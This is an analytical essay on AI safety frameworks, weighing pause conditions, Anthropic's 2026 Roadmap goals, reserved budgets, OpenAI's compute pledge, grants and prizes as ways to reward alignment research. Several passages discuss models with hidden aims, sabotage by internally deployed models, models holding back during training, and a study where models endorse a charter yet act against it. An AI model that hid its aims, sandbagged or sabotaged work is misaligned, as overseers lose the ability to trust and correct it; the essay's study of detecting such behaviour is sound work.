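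A prohibition may be closer to a good RSP than it sounds. *Why do you think RSPs don’t put the burden of proof on labs to show that scaling is safe?*, a comment in the same debate, argues that a good policy would already require a high-quality safety argument before each risky step. The practical difference appears in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where a company can't show that the risk is low and nobody else can convincingly show that it's high. He expects this zone to be very wide. A developer that stops only for proof of danger could continue throughout the zone, while a prohibition would keep it from entering.

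Karnofsky would support a condition like this if governments enforced it. His model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies provide evidence before they can sell a medicine. AI developers would have to address certain subjects, including misalignment, but could choose how to argue that the risk was low. He doesn't want the rules to name particular alignment techniques, because too little is known about which ones will work.

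That freedom also determines which research the prohibition rewards. While a model is weak, its developer can properly rely on its limitations and doesn't need alignment research. Once models are strong, the regulator has to refuse arguments based on containment alone, or companies will keep improving containment instead of alignment. If the rule covers only public release, a company could keep its most dangerous model for internal use, where sabotage might do the most damage. Each company might also wait for a competitor to solve alignment and then copy the published method, which would weaken everyone's incentive to do the research.

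A regulator could accept poor arguments too. The commenter who discussed the burden of proof conceded that it was unclear whether a regulator would insist on good ones. Another commenter worried that officials are used to industries where the best available tests are adequate, because people usually understand what they build. Such officials might approve a model that had passed every existing alignment test, even though the tests weren't good enough.

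A prohibition would have major drawbacks. It would delay models that were in fact safe, along with whatever good they could do, for as long as the research took, even if that was five years. People who expect alignment to be quick, or who doubt that misalignment is a serious danger, have good reason to prefer one of the other designs.

### What happens to conditions that nobody can meet

All four designs face the objection that a company won't keep a condition it can't meet. By Karnofsky's account, the prospect of a pause at ASL-4 put pressure on Anthropic to find that its models fell short of the threshold, which suggests that a severe condition can distort the risk assessment before anyone breaks the promise. In *responsible scaling policy v3* he compares setting targets to running, where someone trying to beat a personal record will finish faster than someone trying to beat the world record.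 A condition on alignment may be closer to the world record. He sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risks of misalignment very well, but also a real chance that they will have to make an educated guess.

Companies can also rewrite the promise. A critic in the same discussion said that Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, had presented the RSP as a firm commitment. Hubinger answered that the old policy had stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might change the policy was a separate question. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later. Hubinger is right about what the policy said, but whether the company might change it matters more for incentives, because people won't spend years working to meet a condition they expect the company to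 remove.

Outside enforcement would deal with much of this. A company can't amend a law by itself, and if the law also binds its competitors, stopping no longer gives them the lead. Hubinger had hoped that voluntary commitments would lead to such laws, because he thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most companies had accepted a standard. National law wouldn't solve the problem of competitors abroad, and legislators, like companies, can weaken a rule under pressure, though they have to do it in public.

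Enforcement does less to correct biased risk assessment. If crossing a threshold legally obliges a company to stop, its staff have even more reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, so the regulator would need its own testers, with access to the models and the training records. A default prohibition reduces this pressure because the company doesn't gain by leaving it unclear whether the model is dangerous, though it would still want to exaggerate the evidence of safety.

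An alignment test may also have to exist before governments will require it. Karnofsky has observed that governments find it much easier to require practices that AI companies already follow than ones nobody follows yet. That favors classifiers and security controls over an alignment test that no developer has ever passed. One of Hubinger's critics insisted that governments must make such tests compulsory before they become necessary, whether or not they exist by then. But if Karnofsky is right, someone first has to build an alignment test and show that it works on a real model, while no rule gives them a commercial reason to do so.

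## How could frameworks reward alignment research before a threshold is crossed?

A framework could reward alignment research early by requiring a developer to do the research, whether or not it succeeds. The developer could publish research goals, reserve staff and computing power for the work, or help pay outsiders to do it. None of these requires first inventing a test of whether a model is aligned. But a company can often meet such requirements with work it would have done anyway. Anthropic has tried public goals but currently has none for alignment.

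### Karnofsky's case for goals within reach

In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky argued that a company should set public goals that are ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial". Anthropic had based its older conditions on what would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone could meet them in time. He went along with this in 2023 partly because he assumed that companies would object to impossible requirements, and that some requirements that looked impossible might turn out to be achievable.

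A goal is robustly beneficial if the company is unlikely to regret it after learning more about what it required and what else the same people could have done. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He fears that staff who think a safety goal is unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may turn against safety work in general.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced with version 3.0 of its policy, is his attempt to put this into practice. For each proposed goal, he and his colleagues asked who would have to take part, whether those people thought it was doable, and when the company might regret the commitment. GovAI points out that the goals aren't hard commitments and that Anthropic judges its own progress. A critique on LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found nothing in the Roadmap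 likely to constrain the company significantly.

The threat of embarrassment at missing a public goal may be enough to move along a project like the ASL-3 classifiers, where much of the difficulty was getting busy departments to cooperate. A few researchers trying to work out what a model is aiming at depend less on other departments. They need colleagues, computing power and time, and a public goal helps them only if it leads managers to provide more of these.

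### What the alignment goal asked for

The version of the Roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published in May had seven goals: two on security, two on safeguards against misuse, and one each on alignment, policy and monitoring the company's own AI development.

The alignment goal, due on 1 October, was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the full text. The company promised to:

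- keep the public constitution in step with the one it used in training;
- check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the constitution, of a kind that Claude itself could detect;
- assess the behaviour of its most capable new models, using interpretability to learn something that behavioural tests alone would miss;
- thoroughly test its own arguments about alignment, probably by checking whether its assessments could catch models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

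Most of this is applied alignment work. If Claude can detect a conflict with the constitution, the overseers of a similarly capable model already have a tool for finding it. The work on interpretability and deliberately misaligned models is closer to fundamental research, because it tests whether an auditor can find a model's hidden aim. But Anthropic promised to use and improve such methods on its current models, and set no target for methods that would work on models more capable than their overseers.

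The goal wasn't especially ambitious either. Anthropic wrote that its existing practices were "already fairly similar". It was highly confident that it could meet the parts of the assessment that didn't involve interpretability, and moderately confident about the rest.

### Which goals Anthropic met

The table lists every Roadmap goal due by the end of 2026, and one due on January 1, 2027 that Anthropic finished early. Anthropic judged the outcomes itself.

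| Goal | Original due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, announced on 2 April |
| First phase of a mock research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly" met |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Met, announced on 8 July |
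| Prototype for proving which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Proposal on embedding outside evaluators in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Set on 19 October and not yet due then |
| Internal red-teaming that beats the bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

This is a good record for voluntary goals, and the company explained the one delay. In May it moved people from the mock environment to a broad effort to fix ordinary security weaknesses, which it thought would do more good.

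On alignment, Anthropic kept its constitution public and up to date, and made interpretability a regular part of its assessments. It tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks had found nothing its other reviews missed.

Dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable, but this one looked only for egregious conflicts that Claude could recognise, so it couldn't reveal much about subtler ones. Anthropic's other reviews had found plenty of faulty training environments in April. Two reviews can agree because both are accurate or because both miss the same things.

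When Anthropic (2026) updated the Roadmap on 19 October, it retired the alignment goal "in its current form" and didn't replace it, saying it wanted more time to consider which goals were most effective for alignment. It promised to keep updating the public constitution. The same update added two policy goals and extended the main security goal to cover the company's new data centres. That left five goals, none mainly about alignment. Twenty-two days later, in the stock-market filing that Zinner quoted, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

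Anthropic hasn't abandoned alignment research despite the missing goal. Its policy still requires alignment assessments past that threshold, and under the Roadmap it still expects to have "systematic alignment audits" in place by then. In May, Anthropic also decided that data retention didn't need a new goal because other internal processes would provide enough pressure, but it gave no such reason for alignment. If public goals direct effort, as Karnofsky believes, managers now have one less reason to protect alignment research when security or misuse work runs late.

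### Does "achievable" exclude fundamental problems?

Karnofsky wrote that much of the work on misaligned, power-seeking AI "has large exploratory components", and that it's very hard to say whether it will succeed. He was explaining why Anthropic shouldn't promise to pause until the work was done. The same uncertainty makes it hard to call solving alignment an achievable goal, so a company that strictly follows his advice might never list it as one.

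The red-teaming goal shows that Anthropic will accept some uncertainty. When the company set it, it had only moderate confidence of success and warned that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict". But it knew how to recognize success. It compared its automated system with the best human attack on each of 24 combinations of eight questions from its bug bounties and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 and tied one, taking one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. Nobody can design a comparable test of whether a superhuman model has the intended aims.

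The ambitious security projects suggest a way round the problem. In April, Anthropic set a modest goal for the first phase of its work on isolated networks. It would list the necessary components, estimate the costs and decide what to do next, without promising to move its research onto such networks. By May, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. It kept the goal but extended the deadline, and said openly that it might later give the project a lower priority. By October it had built a prototype and measured some of the lost productivity, though without the matching physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

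Alignment researchers could have goals of the same kind. A company might promise that by a certain date one team would train hidden aims into 20 models and several other teams would try to find them without being told what they were. It would also promise to publish the results, however bad. It could then repeat the exercise with auditors weaker than the models they examined. The auditors may not succeed, but the company can certainly run the experiment. Buhl and colleagues' debate proposal offers other steps, such as testing whether a model that stops improving in training is holding back.

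Requiring goals to be "achievable" excludes fundamental problems only if the goal is to solve them. If the goals are single steps instead, a company could complete one experiment after another without getting closer to an answer. Outside researchers would need to help choose the steps and say, after each one, whether the next still made sense.

### A third of the budget

Another approach is to set how much a company puts into the research. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024.

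A required budget share has an advantage over a research goal because a company can meet it even when nobody knows which line of research will work. The required spending also grows with the company. But a share set aside for safety and ethical use can go to far more than alignment. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and engineers who all cost the same, with 100 working on alignment, 100 on misuse classifiers and 140 on security. If it counts all 340 as safety staff, it already spends more than a third of its budget on safety and can meet a one-third requirement without moving or hiring anyone.

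The company could even reach the target while cutting alignment research. Suppose the same company had only 290 safety staff, including the 100 on alignment. If it hired 65 more security engineers and moved 50 alignment researchers to security, it would have 355 safety staff out of 1,065, exactly a third, but half as many alignment researchers as before.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly made a narrower promise that its Superalignment team would get, over the next four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team did fundamental alignment research, so the pledge was close to what critics of tripwires want.

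Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything near that share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team lasted less than one of the four years.

OpenAI's wording didn't make clear whether the team would get the same amount each year or whether the company could leave most of it until the end. The words "to date" also fixed the amount while the company kept growing. If OpenAI had given the team a fifth of its 2023 capacity every year while its total capacity doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth.

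Companies could still meet a better-defined pledge by relabelling work they already do. They use a lot of computing power to train models to follow instructions and tell the truth, and to run the models that grade behaviour during training. This is applied alignment work, so a company could honestly report it as alignment. But customers won't buy a model that ignores instructions, so the company would have spent most of the money anyway.

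A framework could limit relabelling by excluding any work the company needs to release a model or satisfy another condition. An auditor could pick projects at random and ask the staff whether they would continue the work if no launch depended on the results. This rule would make the reported share meaningful, though it would wrongly exclude some useful research, such as the internal probes that began as a cheaper way to block dangerous requests and might also help detect deception.

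In its analysis of version 3.0, GovAI suggested a commitment of this kind, a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals in Anthropic's Roadmap, and thought it would cost relatively little. A minimum would have a visible effect only when meeting a deadline is valuable enough. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has 100 safety researchers, must reserve 50 of them for alignment. When passing is worth 200, this changes nothing, because the company would leave 54 there anyway. When passing is worth 1,000, the reserve keeps 28 more people on alignment and lowers the company's chance of passing from 98 to 92 percent.

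### Reserving the labour of AI systems

As AI systems do more of the research, committing a share of human staff to alignment will matter less than committing a share of AI labour. Carlsmith has urged people to try very hard to use such labour for safety, and one of his worries about automated alignment research is that companies will give it too few resources. A company could address this by promising to spend a fixed percentage of its research agents' working time on alignment.

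Suppose the agents can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the company reserves 20 percent of their time for alignment, which is equivalent to 200 researchers. If the agents later do the work of 10,000, alignment gets the equivalent of 2,000 without a new decision, whereas a commitment to keep 100 human researchers on alignment would not grow.

Agent hours are even easier to relabel than human ones, because agents don't object to pointless work. A company could meet its quota by running agents overnight on faults that are already measured, such as flattery. Chen and colleagues' study suggests that agents would do this well, but it wouldn't advance the harder problems. A company would also need to reserve enough computing power for the agents' experiments and enough people to choose the questions and check the answers. If 2,000 agents each produce a paper every month and 50 people can each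 check ten, three-quarters of the papers will go unchecked.

### Paying people outside the companies

Outside funders can support alignment research without asking a company to choose between it and a launch. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calls Open Philanthropy the field's largest philanthropic funder.

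In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and several governments and charities. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, plus some computing power, and would average £450,000 if the 60 projects shared the whole sum. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £27 million would fund the 100-person safety staff in the earlier example for less than two years.

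More people wanted to do this research than the project could fund. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* counts over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and team strength, then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) left only one week between the deadline and the first results.

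Many of the grants went to research that no current tripwire would lead a company to do. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that is meant to have as little tendency as possible to act on its own. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable outcomes.

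Some of these projects also show why it is hard to fund alignment alone. The Stanford team will test whether a change to its method makes training faster and improves performance, which would interest any AI company. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. Other people assessed the proposals, so his seat doesn't mean he influenced LawZero's grant, but in such a small field the best-qualified judges will often have ties to the applicants.

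### What the grants have produced so far

Seven months is too short to judge fundamental research, but some papers have appeared. Bergemann and Morris wrote one with Andrew Koh on designing incentives for alignment and control. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), funded by the Australian government department in the coalition, already cites it.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), another study supported by the project, tested a popular idea for giving models good motives. In alignment midtraining, developers train a model on many documents about the principles it should follow, then on examples of good behaviour, hoping it will apply the principles in situations the examples don't cover. The study used an invented job in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. One model was trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of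 words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

In new cases where the charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, changed to favour profit. The resulting model followed the charter in only 13 percent of cases. Yet in conversation both models recalled and endorsed the charter about equally, so just asking them about their principles wouldn't have revealed the difference.

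The documents did help somewhat with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed those rules 53 percent of the time after reading about them, compared with 19 percent for a model that had read unrelated text. The job was artificial, and Baines and colleagues accept that leading companies may use better methods than the public knows about. Still, the result is useful evidence about the fundamental problem of how to tell which motive a model has learned when its training examples fit more than one. It is also largely negative about a method that companies might like to rely on, and outside researchers have less to lose than those companies do by publishing such a result.

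### When the money stops or goes elsewhere

UK AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026. A later notice on *The Alignment Project* says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who might leave a company or change subject for this work can't plan around a fund that may run only once.

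Governments also have to fund work on other AI risks. In October 2026 Britain promised AISI another £120 million, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government presented the package as protection against cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats", so alignment grants will have to compete with more immediate work even inside the institute.

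Industry funding can also favor the work that tripwires require over alignment research. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes grants to test AI agents' cyber skills, study how much AI helps people attack industrial control systems, and test whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. These are capability evaluations, which companies need for their tripwires, so outside funding doesn't correct the imbalance unless someone reserves it for alignment.

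Prizes differ from grants because the sponsor pays only for results. In early 2022, Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Nobody could test a complete solution, so the judges rewarded proposals that overcame the objections the judges had published. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The judges could recognise progress even though none of the proposals solved the problem. The risks are that people will write for the judges and that only those who can afford to work unpaid will enter.

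### Comparing the rewards

| Reward | What people measure | How to game it | Who pays | Would it survive competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goals | Whether the company did what it announced | Announce work already under way; retire awkward goals | The company | Yes, because missing a goal doesn't stop development |
| Reserved budget, computing power or AI labour | Resources spent | Relabel product, security or misuse work | The company, through slower progress on capabilities | Poorly, unless competitors reserve as much |
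| Grants | Quality of proposals and published work | Present existing research as alignment | Taxpayers, charities and companies | Yes, but only while funders renew it |
| Prizes | Results that convince the judges | Write for the judges | The sponsor, only for results | Yes |

Reserving resources for alignment research is the option most exposed to competition because it is the most expensive. If one of two companies with equal computing power reserves a fifth of it for alignment and the other reserves none, the second has 25 percent more for everything else, or 50 percent more if the first reserves a third. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same reasoning would apply to a large reserve. A law or agreement requiring every leading developer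 to reserve the same share would remove most of this disadvantage.

### Joining them to a tripwire

Despite that drawback, a reserve is the best candidate to attach to a tripwire. A framework could let a developer continue past a capability level only if it devoted a stated share of its computing power and AI labour to alignment research, with an outside auditor checking the accounts every few months. Every company could meet this condition on the day it took effect, unlike a condition that required proof of alignment. Managers would have the same commercial reason to staff alignment research that they now have to build classifiers.

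The share reserved for alignment research could rise in steps, for example from 10 percent now to 20 percent at an early tripwire and a third when AI automates research. It would have to start now because a tripwire may give far less warning than a long research programme needs. Small steps should also put less pressure on risk assessments, because a company that had to reserve another 10 percent would have less reason to deny that its model had reached a threshold than one that had to stop.

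According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in version 3.0 of its framework to pursue the relevant public Roadmap goals once it reached the threshold for automated research. But the company can retire a goal shortly before the threshold applies, as the dates in autumn 2026 show. A framework could prevent this by requiring a replacement, approved by someone outside the company, before any alignment goal lapses.

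A framework could require a developer whose model reaches an early tripwire to pay a set amount into an independent fund for alignment research. The fund would choose the projects, so the developer couldn't meet the requirement by relabelling its own work as alignment research. The fund's researchers would also need access to the most capable models, or they might spend years on problems that appear only in weaker ones.

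A prize is harder to attach, since a developer can't control whether anyone wins it. But a fund of this kind could offer one for the alignment test that frameworks lack. The fund would pay the prize once a test had repeatedly found hidden aims planted by other researchers and sceptical experts had accepted the test. Companies could then write the winning test into their conditions, but they would need to take into account that a planted aim may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.
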